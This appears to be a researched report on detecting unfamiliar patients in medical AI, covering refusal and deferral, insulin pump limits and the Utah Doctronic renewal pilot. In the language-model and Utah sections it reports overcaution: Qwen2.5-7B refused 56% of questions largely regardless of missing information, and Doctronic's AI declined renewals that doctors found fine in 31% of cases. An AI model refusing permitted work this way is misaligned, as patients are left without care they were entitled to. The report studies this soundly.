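Many scores assume that a model chooses between classes, but some models output something else, such as a dose. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores on models that predicted how long patients with head and neck cancer would survive, based on CT scans from 2,366 people. The researchers trained each model on scans taken with one scanner setting and tested it on scans taken with another, such as slices 2.5 mm thick instead of 2 mm. The changes generally made the survival predictions worse, but several standard detectors were slightly worse than chance at noticing them, with average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.49.

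Zhao and colleagues propose a replacement that adds up how far a patient's predicted risk lies above the training average in each period, and they report that it is more robust. But differences below the average count as negative, so a patient with an unusually low predicted risk gets a low score even if the scan is very unusual. A similar score for a dosing model would flag high doses but not low ones. The experiment tested scanner settings and provides no direct evidence about physiology, but a developer who uses a detector from image classification for a dosing model should expect the same mismatch.

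Tests can also make detectors look better than they are. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied models that predict by comparing a new case with a table of labelled examples. In many tables, one person, shop or region contributes several rows. Splitting the rows at random puts some of a person's rows in the table and others in the test, so the test rows look very familiar. When the researchers tested the detectors on people and other sources that were new to the table, the AUROC of all eight fell by 5 to 16 percentage points.

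One of the study's datasets, which records gestures, shows how severe this problem can be. The model's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.51 for the same classes from new sources, and 0.76 for a class that was missing from the table. A detector that flags low confidence would have flagged the known classes from new sources before the unknown class. The study isn't medical, but nearly every patient who asks for advice is new to the system, so the same mistake in a medical test would matter a great deal.

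Wu and colleagues propose taking some sources out of the table, scoring them against the rest, and using the results to learn how an ordinary new source scores. A developer with records from several hospitals could do the same by leaving out one hospital at a time. On 14 tables, the method beat a tuned nearest-neighbour detector by 7.4 points. Its theory assumes that future sources come from the same population as those in the table, so it has the same limit as conformal prediction.

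No single detection score has proved best. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that, in tests on everyday images, the best detectors depended on the type of network and on how far the new images were from the training data. The researchers could predict a good shortlist from measurements of the trained network alone, which would help developers who have no unfamiliar cases to test on. It is still unclear whether this carries over to patient records.

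### Unfamiliar patients and wrong answers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that improving the usual detection scores can't solve the problem. Some detectors treat an uncertain answer as a sign of an unfamiliar case, and others look for an unusual internal representation. Neither is the same as coming from outside the training distribution, so they argue that some errors will remain however good the model is, even with larger models and more data.

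A patient needs to know whether the model's answer is wrong, and detecting that she is unfamiliar doesn't settle this, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar patient and wrong about a familiar one. In experiments by Ulmer and colleagues, density methods could distinguish two datasets that hardly overlapped, yet models trained on one predicted deaths well in the other. When the researchers removed emergency admissions from the training data, detectors flagged that group barely better than chance, even though the models' AUROC for predicting death in it was only 0.71 to 0.74. A hospital relying on those detectors would have been warned about patients whose predictions were good, while poor predictions for others went unflagged.

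Lu and Ishwaran try to close part of this gap by ignoring differences that don't affect the prediction. They train a random forest and look at the rules that sort patients into groups. A variable matters if dropping its condition from a rule changes the outcomes in the group, and otherwise it counts as noise. The detector then compares a new patient with similar training patients on only the variables that matter. In the example with 70 measurements, this could keep 69 harmless differences from hiding the one dangerous one.

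They also state that no such method can detect a case where the inputs look ordinary and only their relation to the right answer has changed, because the score is calculated from the inputs. This applies to the patients who lack an enzyme, and largely to the woman at home. A detector could flag her only if her combination of medicines was rare in the data, and it is fairly common.

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a medical model performs worse on less familiar patients. Three Dutch hospitals use software that predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care will die or return within seven days. The researchers had records from 44,837 patients. They trained a version of the model for each hospital, plus a pooled version for two of them, and used reconstruction error to score how unfamiliar patients were.

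Every version did worse for the most unfamiliar 1% of patients. Among the rest, the version from the university hospital got worse as patients became less familiar, while the others stayed about level, at a lower standard. Once the researchers left out heart surgery patients, all versions performed about equally. So only a very high unfamiliarity score was a fair warning of worse performance.

Heart surgery patients also show that a model can estimate risk less accurately than another model despite having learned from far more patients of that kind. At the university hospital, 2.2% of these patients died or returned to intensive care within a week. One of the other two hospitals performs no heart surgery, and its model predicted an average risk of 6.0% for them. The third hospital treats thousands of heart surgery patients, and its model predicted 8.5%, though it may have been somewhat better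 at ranking the university hospital's patients by risk.

The clearest evidence that detection and reliability do not always go together comes from fetal ultrasound. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained networks for the main task of classifying images as showing the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They trained others to identify the scanner, the type of image or the mother's weight group. Each network also gave an uncertainty score. The four tasks, eight ways of measuring uncertainty and five repeats produced 160 models.

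The networks that identified scanners were best at flagging images from other places, including images that African clinics had taken with simpler equipment. The researchers then used each score to decide when the anatomy classifier should abstain, and measured its accuracy on the remaining images at different thresholds. The scanner networks' scores did worse on this test than the anatomy networks' own uncertainty. An image from an unfamiliar scanner can look odd and still clearly show a thigh bone, so abstaining on it does not improve accuracy.

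Wong and colleagues conclude from this that a hospital should choose its detector by purpose. It needs one that is good at detecting unfamiliar images to find out whether the incoming images have changed, and a score that predicts wrong answers to decide which cases a clinician should see. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found something similar on everyday images. Simple scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at finding mistakes on familiar kinds of image, though other scores often did better at finding unfamiliar ones. A published AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that a system will abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

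### False alarms when unfamiliar patients are rare

Suppose 10,000 people ask a system for a dose, and 100 of them are unfamiliar. A detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar people and 20% of the familiar ones. It catches 95 unfamiliar people and misses five, but it also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 familiar people. Only 95 of its 2,075 flags, or about one in 22, are correct.

This would be a good detector by the standards of the tests above. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it has an AUROC of about 0.96. The same assumption gives the number of false alarms for other detectors that catch 95 of the 100:

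| AUROC | Ordinary people flagged, out of 9,900 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,405 | 95% |
| 0.57 | about 9,100 | 92% |
| 0.90 | about 4,300 | 43% |
| 0.96 | about 2,000 | 20% |
| 0.99 | about 500 | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.5 means that the score is no better than chance at distinguishing unfamiliar patients from familiar ones, so catching 95% of the unfamiliar patients requires flagging about 95% of all patients. The best result for younger patients in MIMIC-IV, 0.57, is barely better. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, about five in six flags are false.

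Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar people. A detector with an AUROC of 0.96 and a threshold that flags only 1% of ordinary people would raise 99 false alarms and catch about 56 of the 100 unfamiliar people. The other 44 would get their doses without a warning. The better threshold depends on how dangerous a missed case is and how burdensome each false alarm is, so developers can't choose it from measures of the detector alone.

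Unfamiliar patients may also be more or less common than 1%. In a kidney clinic that uses a model trained on the general population, they could make up a third of patients, and most of the same detector's flags would then be correct.

### What detectors can catch cheaply

Detection is easiest to justify for gross outliers and input errors. Laboratories report creatinine in either mg/dL or µmol/L, and the figure in µmol/L is about 88 times the figure in mg/dL. If someone enters a normal result of 88 µmol/L in a field for mg/dL, the software receives a value no living patient could have, and a fixed limit will reject it. Such a limit needs no machine learning and almost never flags an ordinary patient. Because so many classifiers became more confident about corrupted records, leaving it out would be hard to defend.

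Fixed limits miss errors that produce a possible value. A misplaced decimal point can turn a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL into 9.0, which is common among people on dialysis. A detector that checks combinations of values might flag the 9.0 because this patient's other kidney results are normal. In tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, the best detectors of this kind identified tenfold errors moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.78.

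Detectors can also be fast. Zadorozhny and colleagues found that an autoencoder and a simple density model took almost 30 times less computing time than the other methods they tried. An autoencoder also shows which input it rebuilt worst, so a reviewer can check that number first. For image systems, the equivalent of a typing error is uploading the wrong picture. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a chest X-ray system with a detection layer meant to catch, among other things, X-rays of arms and legs uploaded by mistake.

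A detector that can barely tell whether one patient is unfamiliar can still show a hospital that its patients have changed. At an AUROC of 0.57, the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients differ by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. But if 400 unfamiliar patients arrive, their average score will be about five standard errors above the usual average, which is very unlikely to be chance. The hospital could then test the model again, but this would not help patients who had already acted on a wrong dose.

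These studies all scored images or tables of measurements, so language models need different methods. A language model computes probabilities for pieces of text, so a low probability for "800 mg" may only mean that the model was almost as likely to write "0.8 g". The nearest equivalent to an ensemble is to ask the same question several times and compare the doses. A program could flag a spread as wide as the elevenfold one in the antibiotic study without needing the correct dose, but it would miss a wrong dose that the model gave every time.

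## Refusing, referring and setting operating limits

Flagging an unfamiliar patient helps only if the system then does something other than give its usual answer. A system that flags the man with failing kidneys, who needs 100 mg a day instead of the decision tree's 410 mg, has four options:

- Refuse: give no dose.
- Refer: pass the case to a clinician, who chooses the dose.
- Fall back: ignore the model and use a simpler rule, such as 10 mg for every mL/min of clearance.
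- Cap: give the model's dose, but never more than a fixed maximum.

With a cap of 200 mg, he would get twice what he needs instead of four times. But a patient with a clearance of 120 mL/min, who needs 1,200 mg, would also get only 200 mg. If the developer raises the cap to 1,200 mg to suit everyone, it no longer affects the 410 mg dose. A single cap is good at stopping absurd doses, such as those from a misplaced decimal point, but often misses a dose that is too high for one patient and ordinary for others.

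The simpler rule gives this man the right dose if his recorded clearance is correct. It would give 270 mg for the woman whose creatinine was still rising, because the formula put her clearance at 27 mL/min when her kidneys were clearing almost nothing.

### When a system should answer

Choosing between an answer and a refusal means comparing two costs. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, H the harm if it is, and c the cost of refusing. If a right answer costs nothing, the system should answer only when:

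p × H < c

The highest acceptable error probability is c / H, where c is the harm from refusing and H is the harm from a wrong answer. If a wrong dose does 100 units of harm and a refusal does 2, because the patient waits an hour for a doctor, the limit is 2%. If the patient can't reach a clinician and a refusal does 20 units of harm, the limit rises to 20%. The limit is also 20% for a less dangerous drug, where a wrong dose does 10 units of harm and a refusal does 2.

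A patient with nobody else to ask can reasonably accept a riskier answer, but a model's error rate is least well known for patients unlike those in its training data. Suppose a model is wrong for 1% of ordinary patients, and its developer suspects that it may be wrong for 60% of patients in one unfamiliar group. If q is the probability that this suspicion is correct, and the error rate is otherwise 1%, the overall probability of error for a patient in that group is 0.01 + 0.59q.

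When the loss from refusing is 2, the system should refuse if q is above about 2%. Almost any doubt is enough, so the developer doesn't need a good estimate of q. When the loss is 20, the system should refuse only if q is above about 32%. Two sensible developers could easily disagree about whether q is 20% or 40%, and one system would then advise a patient whom the other would refuse. Refusing does more harm when no clinician can take over, so that is when the decision depends most on a guess about q.

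The harm done by withholding the dose also depends on what else the system tells the patient. If it tells the woman at home only to consult a doctor, she may guess a dose or ask another chatbot. Telling her that passing little urine while taking these three medicines can mean kidney failure, and that she needs a blood test today, could help her more than the dose she asked for.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

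In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Researchers measure its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its risk, the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If it refuses the 200 cases it is least confident about, and these include 70 of the errors, its coverage is 80% and its risk falls from 10% to 3.75%. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, the 200 refusals would remove only about 20 errors, and its risk would stay at about 10%.

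Learning to defer also takes the clinician's accuracy into account. The system trains on cases that include both the right answer and a clinician's decision, and it hands over a case when the clinician is more likely to be right. For one patient, the model might have a 10% chance of error and the clinician 2%. For another, the model might have a 30% chance and the clinician 40%. A system that has learned to defer would hand over the first patient and keep the second, while one that uses only its own confidence would hand over the second before the first.

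This is a better rule in principle, but it needs records of how well clinicians did with similar patients. For a rare combination of conditions, those records may be as scarce as the training cases. The rule also assumes that a clinician is available.

### Tests of refusal in language models

Language models can refuse in ordinary words without a separate detector, but they need to notice when they lack a fact that decides the answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* with about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half from US medical licensing exams and half from AMBOSS, a private question bank. They had a language model find the most informative fact in each question and rewrite the question without it. They then tested models on both versions, with and without an extra option to abstain.

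Annotators reviewed 49 of the shortened questions and judged that a clinician would have held back or asked for more information in 38 of them. The models in this part of the study, from Alibaba's Qwen family, abstained in only 5 of those 38 (13%) and in 2 of the other 11. Most of their abstentions were therefore justified, but they answered 33 questions that they should not have. Because the sample is small, the true abstention rate on questions like those 38 could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 28%.

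OpenAI's GPT-4.1 never abstained in the published results. In one set of AMBOSS tests, its accuracy fell from 82% on the original questions to 65% on those that lacked the key fact and offered the option to abstain. A 35% chance of error exceeds both limits in the example, so by that rule the model should have refused such questions even when the penalty for refusing was 20.

The zero for GPT-4.1 calls for some caution. The instructions said that one option was correct and asked for the model's best effort, which discourages abstaining. Also, some results for other GPT models are identical to four digits with and without the key fact, so the table may contain errors.

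A high refusal rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, got 46% of the original AMBOSS questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it refused 56% of them and got 57% of the rest right. Removing the key fact from the questions raised its refusal rate only to 66%, so most of its refusals had little to do with whether the question contained enough information.

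Machcha and colleagues found that, across the models, offering the option to abstain increased uncertainty much more than removing the key fact did. Using larger models or asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may refuse more sensibly.

A developer can also put a separate filter in front of the language model. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Shankar, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a system that answers women's health questions from a set of clinical guidelines. A small network is trained to give each question a score, called its energy, that is low if the guidelines cover the question and high if they don't. The system abstains when the score is above a threshold.

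The hardest test used altered questions that closely resembled real ones. A program took questions about obstetrics and gynaecology and replaced the medical terms with those of another specialty, so that a question about the uterus became one about the prostate. The energy score separated the altered questions from the real ones with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.950 for an ordinary classifier's confidence. At a 95% true positive rate, the false positive rate was 23.5% for the energy score and 33.1% for the classifier's confidence.

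A nearest-neighbour method was almost perfect on questions from clearly different subjects, with an AUROC above 0.998, but scored 0.855 on the near misses. The energy model's AUROC on a mixture of near and far questions fell from 0.97 to 0.79 when it was trained without near misses. Developers can supply near misses for training only if they can anticipate how patients will be unusual.

Neither study tested unusual physiology. An exam question with a fact removed resembles the case of the woman at home who doesn't know about her kidneys, but the patients in the exams weren't selected for unusual bodies. The energy filter checks whether a question is on topic, and a question about a standard drug in pregnancy is on topic even if the woman asking has one kidney and weighs 180 kg. A direct test would give a model pairs of cases that differ only in one value, such as a clearance of 90 or 9 mL/min,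 and count how often it changed the dose, refused, or gave the same dose in both cases.

### Insulin pumps that need no approval for each dose

An automated insulin device that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, and no clinician approves them in advance. Control-IQ+, software for Tandem Diabetes Care insulin pumps, is a useful example because regulators' documents describe its limits in detail.

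FDA (2026), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, lists the software's permitted uses. People with type 1 diabetes can use it from the age of 2, and people with type 2 from 18. In April 2026, FDA added use during pregnancy for women with type 1, as long as the glucose sensor is also suitable for pregnancy. Users must enter their weight and total daily insulin. Tandem Diabetes Care (2025) warns against using the software for anyone who weighs less than 20 pounds (9 kg) or needs less than 5 units of insulin a day. Dexcom, which makes a compatible sensor, calls these required minimum values in *Connect with the Tandem Mobi system*.

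The limits used to be narrower. FDA (2023) compares the earlier version with the one it allowed in November 2023:

| Limit | Earlier version | From November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age with type 1 diabetes | 6 years | 2 years |
| Body weight | 25–140 kg | 9–200 kg |
| Total daily insulin | 10–100 units | 5–200 units |
| Highest programmed background rate in automated mode | 3 units an hour | 15 units an hour |

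The old cap on background insulin, 3 units an hour, shows how hard it is to choose one number for everybody. It was too low for some adults. If a clinician had programmed 4 units an hour, the automated mode reduced it to 3, so the patient got a quarter less than intended. The cap was also far too high to protect a small child who needs 5 units a day, because 3 units an hour would deliver that amount in 100 minutes.

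The evidence for the wider limits was also uneven. The one trial in FDA's 2023 summary enrolled 102 children aged 2 to 5, so it supports the lower age limit but can't show how the software performs in an adult who weighs 190 kg or needs 180 units a day. The summary also cites software testing, which can show that a program follows its specification but not that the specification suits such a patient.

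The software has further limits on each dose. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, and diaTribe describes what the original version does with the prediction:

| Predicted glucose | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Stop background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 mg/dL | Reduce background insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 mg/dL | Keep the programmed settings |
| Above 160 mg/dL | Increase background insulin |
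| Above 180 mg/dL | Also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

The device gives about 60% of the full correction dose, with a target of 110 mg/dL. Suppose predicted glucose is 230 mg/dL and the patient's settings are based on one unit lowering glucose by 40 mg/dL. The full correction would be (230 − 110) / 40 = 3 units, so the device gives about 1.8 units, or less if earlier insulin is still working.

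This leaves a margin for error. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 60 mg/dL, the right correction is 2 units, so 1.8 is still safe. But if one unit lowers it by 80 mg/dL, the right correction is 1.5 units and the device gives too much. The 60% rule protects patients whose insulin sensitivity is up to about 1.7 times what the settings assume.

Clinicians still have a large part in this system. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System with Control-IQ+ Technology* says that the pump isn't intended for people who can't or won't see a healthcare provider regularly, and that only the provider can determine settings such as the background rate and correction factor. Cambridge University Hospitals also tells patients to count carbohydrates and give meal doses on time, because the system responds less well to rapid changes after food or exercise.

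### What the insulin trials found

In a four-month trial with 101 children aged 6 to 13, those using Control-IQ had glucose in the target range 67% of the time, compared with 55% for those using a pump and sensor without the automation, a difference of almost three hours a day (Innolitics' *K200467*, a summary of an FDA file). The trial reported no severe episodes of low glucose and no ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. But even if all 101 children had used the device, zero episodes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% over the trial.

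Innolitics' *K243823* reports that in a type 2 diabetes trial, time in range rose by 14% with automated delivery and by 1% without it. One person had a severe episode of low glucose, and it was unclear whether the device had caused it.

The pregnancy trial enrolled 91 women at 14 sites in Canada and Australia. Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ becomes the first approved FDA-cleared AID system* (2026) reports about three more hours a day in the target range for pregnancy. According to FDA's 2026 summary, no new software testing supported the application. The evidence about pregnant women changed, but the limits on weight and daily insulin stayed the same. Before April 2026, a pregnant woman could have had a weight and insulin dose that the software accepted and still been outside its permitted uses.

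Pregnancy also makes the device's targets less suitable. The trial counted glucose between 63 and 140 mg/dL as in range, but in normal mode the software leaves the programmed settings unchanged when it predicts a level of 150. Sleep mode, which targets 112.5 to 120 mg/dL, fits better. The trial still found a benefit, which is a good reason to test a device in an unusual group instead of assuming it will fail there.

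These are strong results by the standards of medical AI, because the trials randomly assigned patients and the devices dosed them directly. They don't transfer easily to other drugs. An insulin pump measures the effect of its doses all day. If it gives too little insulin, it can give more at the next step, and if it gives too much, the patient may be able to correct the error by eating sugar. A language model that recommends a tablet usually gets no measurement afterwards, and a swallowed tablet is hard to remove.

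### When the sensor stops working

An insulin device loses its main protection when it has no sensor reading, so it needs a fallback. A July comparison by ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators, shows that manufacturers have chosen different fallbacks. Tandem's pumps return to the programmed background rate and stop giving automatic corrections. The twiist pump does much the same, returning to programmed rates within 30 minutes once it has gone more than 15 minutes without data.

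After 20 minutes without glucose data, the Omnipod 5 delivers insulin at a background rate that its algorithm has calculated, without adjusting it for glucose. It also does this if it has stopped insulin for a long time, and it asks the user to check their blood glucose. The iLet prompts the user to enter blood glucose readings, so it still gets some feedback, but only if someone is awake and able to respond.

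Returning to programmed rates is safe if those rates still suit the patient. Suppose a clinician set 1 unit an hour, but the patient now needs only half a unit because her kidneys, which remove much of the insulin from the blood, are failing. While the sensor works, the pump reduces her insulin when her glucose falls. If the sensor fails at bedtime, the pump returns to 1 unit an hour and gives her 4 units too many over eight hours. If each unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, the excess is enough to lower it by 160 mg/dL, a potentially fatal drop from a normal level.

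Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such failures in advance. They take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong, then trace the possible causes and add safeguards. For an insulin pump, a missing dose can lead to ketoacidosis and an unwanted one to dangerously low glucose, so both need an alarm or a backup.

Recalls show that some failures still get through. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could drain the pump's battery, causing the pump to shut down and stop delivering insulin. In 2023, Insulet recalled an Android app for the Omnipod 5 that could ignore a decimal point typed at the start of a dose, turning .5 units into 5. Many adults take 5 units with a meal, so a limit on dose size wouldn't necessarily have stopped the error.

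The same approach can apply to learned dosing policies. University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a project that uses expert knowledge to define safety rules for an AI system that recommends sepsis treatment. A rule might, for example, forbid stopping a blood pressure drug in a single step. Such rules don't come from the training data, so they work even for a patient unlike anyone in it, but they cover only the dangers the experts thought of.

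### Unusual patients within every limit

Fixed limits on age, weight and daily insulin can't detect an unusual patient whose values all lie within them. For example, Innolitics lists a label warning against using Control-IQ+ with hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some blood cancers. Hydroxyurea can make certain glucose sensors read too high.

Suppose a 30-year-old who weighs 70 kg and needs 50 units of insulin a day starts taking hydroxyurea. She is well within every numerical limit. Her true glucose is 90 mg/dL, but the device predicts 200 from its sensor readings. Following its rules, it calculates a full correction of (200 − 110) / 40 = 2.25 units and, as a precaution, gives only 60% of it, or 1.35 units. If her settings are right, this dose lowers her true glucose by 54 mg/dL, to 36, which can cause confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness.

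The manufacturer knew about hydroxyurea and could warn against it, but the warning works only if a doctor, pharmacist or patient remembers it, because the patient's weight and daily insulin don't show what other drugs she takes. The software could include a question about hydroxyurea and treat its use as an ordinary operating limit, but no question could cover an interaction that nobody has discovered.

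Failing kidneys are harder to handle this way. The patient may not know about them, so asking her may not help, and the weight and insulin dose she entered months ago still look normal. The glucose sensor gives some protection because it measures the effect of the excess insulin, but the device still calculates meal doses from her old settings, and the insulin stays active for longer than its settings allow for.

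Limits on recorded values would not protect the woman at home asking about a tablet, because none of her values is unusual. A limit on missing information would be more useful. The system could refuse to recommend a dose of any drug that the kidneys clear if the user takes a diuretic, losartan and an anti-inflammatory together and has had no kidney test since starting the combination. That rule would apply to her without the system having to detect that her kidneys had failed.

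The rule would also stop many people whose kidneys are fine. If 1 in 50 people who met it had failing kidneys, it would lead to 49 unnecessary refusals for each person it protected. If each refusal did 2 units of harm because a clinic was nearby, those 50 refusals would do 100 units of harm and prevent about 100, so the rule would break even. If each refusal did 20 units of harm, the same 50 refusals would do 1,000.

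## What supervision means, and how often a clinician catches the error

When a system refuses to give the woman at home a dose, it relies on a clinician to take over. Clinicians can also check the answers that a system does give. There are four degrees of supervision:

- Approval: a clinician checks every piece of advice before it reaches the patient.
- Referral: the system answers most requests itself and passes the rest to a clinician.
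- Audit: the advice goes out at once, and a clinician checks some or all of it afterwards.
- Absence: no clinician checks the advice at any point.

Advice that is only audited afterwards is unsupervised, because the patient may already have taken the tablets by the time of the audit. When a system refers some cases to a clinician and answers the rest itself, the answers it gives itself are also unsupervised.

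Suppose 10,000 people ask a medical AI for a dose, 1% of them are unlike the patients in its training data, and it gives 30% of those a wrong answer. Without a reviewer, all 30 wrong answers reach patients. If a reviewer checks every answer and catches 60% of the wrong ones, that number falls to 12.

The number of errors caught through referral depends on which cases the system passes on. One of the detectors described earlier flags 56 of the 100 unfamiliar people and 99 of the ordinary ones. If wrong answers are as common among the 56 as among the other 44, about 17 of the 30 wrong answers go to the reviewer, who catches 10.

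| Degree | Cases reviewed | Wrong answers that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 10,000 | 12 |
| Referral | 155 | about 20 |
| Audit of 10% | 1,000 | 30, of which the reviewer later finds about 2 |
| Absence | 0 | 30 |

At two minutes a case, approval takes 333 hours and referral takes about five. Referral prevents more than half as many errors as approval in less than 2% of the time, but no reviewer sees the roughly 13 wrong answers that the detector misses.

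The example leaves out mistakes about ordinary patients. If the system is also wrong about 1% of them, that adds 99 errors, more than three times the 30 among unfamiliar patients. A reviewer could catch most of the 99 and hardly any of the 30, and the overall catch rate would still look good.

### Formal and effective review

Review is formal if a clinician's approval is on record, and effective if the clinician would have stopped the advice if it had been wrong. Effective review requires time, information, competence and the authority to overrule the system.

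Suppose the woman at home asks for a repeat prescription, and a doctor has to approve it. If he has 100 requests to review in an hour, he has 36 seconds for hers. If he has enough time but sees only her three-week-old creatinine result, her kidneys look normal. A doctor who knows how little urine she is passing may still miss the danger if he rarely treats kidney patients. And a doctor who sees the danger can't help her if the prescription goes out regardless of what he writes.

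A reviewer who spent more time or care on the same record still would not learn that her kidneys have failed. A doctor can find out by phoning her or ordering a blood test. If the reviewer can only click "approve" or "reject", the review is much less useful for a patient like her.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a system designed to need less supervision over time. The system, from the telehealth company Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician wrote earlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot began in December 2025, after the state agreed to suspend some of its rules on who may prescribe, and that a renewal cost $4.

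The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed in October 2025 despite being titled a draft. A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

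The system can't start a new drug or change a dose, which rules out some of the worst errors described earlier, such as a dose ten times too high. But it can continue a dose that no longer suits the patient, for example because her clearance has fallen by half since the last prescription.

The original list had about 190 drugs. It excluded controlled substances and injections but included the blood thinner apixaban and the diabetes drug metformin, which the kidneys clear. It also included furosemide, losartan and several anti-inflammatories, so the woman at home could have asked to renew any of the drugs that together injured her kidneys.

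The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of the phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review describes a threshold of 250 prescriptions per drug class, and a later Fierce Healthcare report describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases.

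In every phase, the system must refer a request to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor.

Phase one is too small to show much about unusual patients. If 1% of patients are unfamiliar to the system and it is wrong about 30% of those, there is a 47% chance that the first 250 patients include no such error. If the doctors catch 60% of these errors, they have only about a 36% chance of catching any in this phase. Doctronic could therefore pass phase one without its doctors seeing the kind of mistake their review should prevent.

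### The 99.2% figure

Doctronic told the state in its proposal that the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The figure is the company's own, and none of the visits tested renewals.

Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on what has changed since a clinician last chose the drug and dose. A system could be excellent at treating sore throats and poor at noticing that a patient's kidney function has declined over six years on the same tablet. The AI's top diagnosis in the study matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so the treatment plans must often have agreed even when the diagnoses differed. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported in July 2026 that company scientists wrote the paper and that nobody had independently reviewed it.

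### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter with 11 signatures, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The letter is dated 20 April, although KSL dates it to March. The board argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

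The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave KSL the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said that when he sees people after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

A day later, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), state officials refused to suspend the pilot, saying it was already safe because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. They added that phase two would start only after phase one had been consistently safe, and invited the board to look at the data with them.

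Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, said that the system performs more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. No published result supports that claim. His co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the service prevents gaps in treatment and doesn't replace a patient's regular doctor. But that doctor gets no alert about a renewal, so the person who knows the patient best may not find out in time to object.

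### What the reviewing doctors found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

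For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommendations to renew. The first doctor questioned about 65 of them, and about 22 satisfied neither doctor. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepts it is generous. If both had to accept a disputed renewal, at most 91% of the recommended renewals would count as appropriate.

The other 280 requests went to a doctor because the AI didn't recommend renewal. The doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these, or about 87. Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more. This would save time, but the system might also approve some of the other 193, which the doctors agreed needed attention.

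The doctors questioned 9% of the recommendations, so they weren't approving everything. But they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out an over-the-counter painkiller, the doctor could agree with a dangerous renewal, which would raise the agreement rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

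A better test would plant some wrong renewals among the real ones and count how many the doctors stopped. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, with false images of weapons. Some of the planted cases should involve patients with failing kidneys or other unusual physiology, because doctors who reliably catch ordinary mistakes may not catch mistakes in these patients as often.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The company had rated disagreements between its system and the doctors as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Because doctors had approved every renewal, these results reflect the AI and its reviewers together and provide little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone.

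### What the record leaves out

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) explains that a pharmacy record doesn't reliably include recent creatinine results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease or blood pressure readings. It acknowledges that neither this record nor a single conversation with an AI reliably shows whether a long-term dose still suits a patient whose kidney function is changing.

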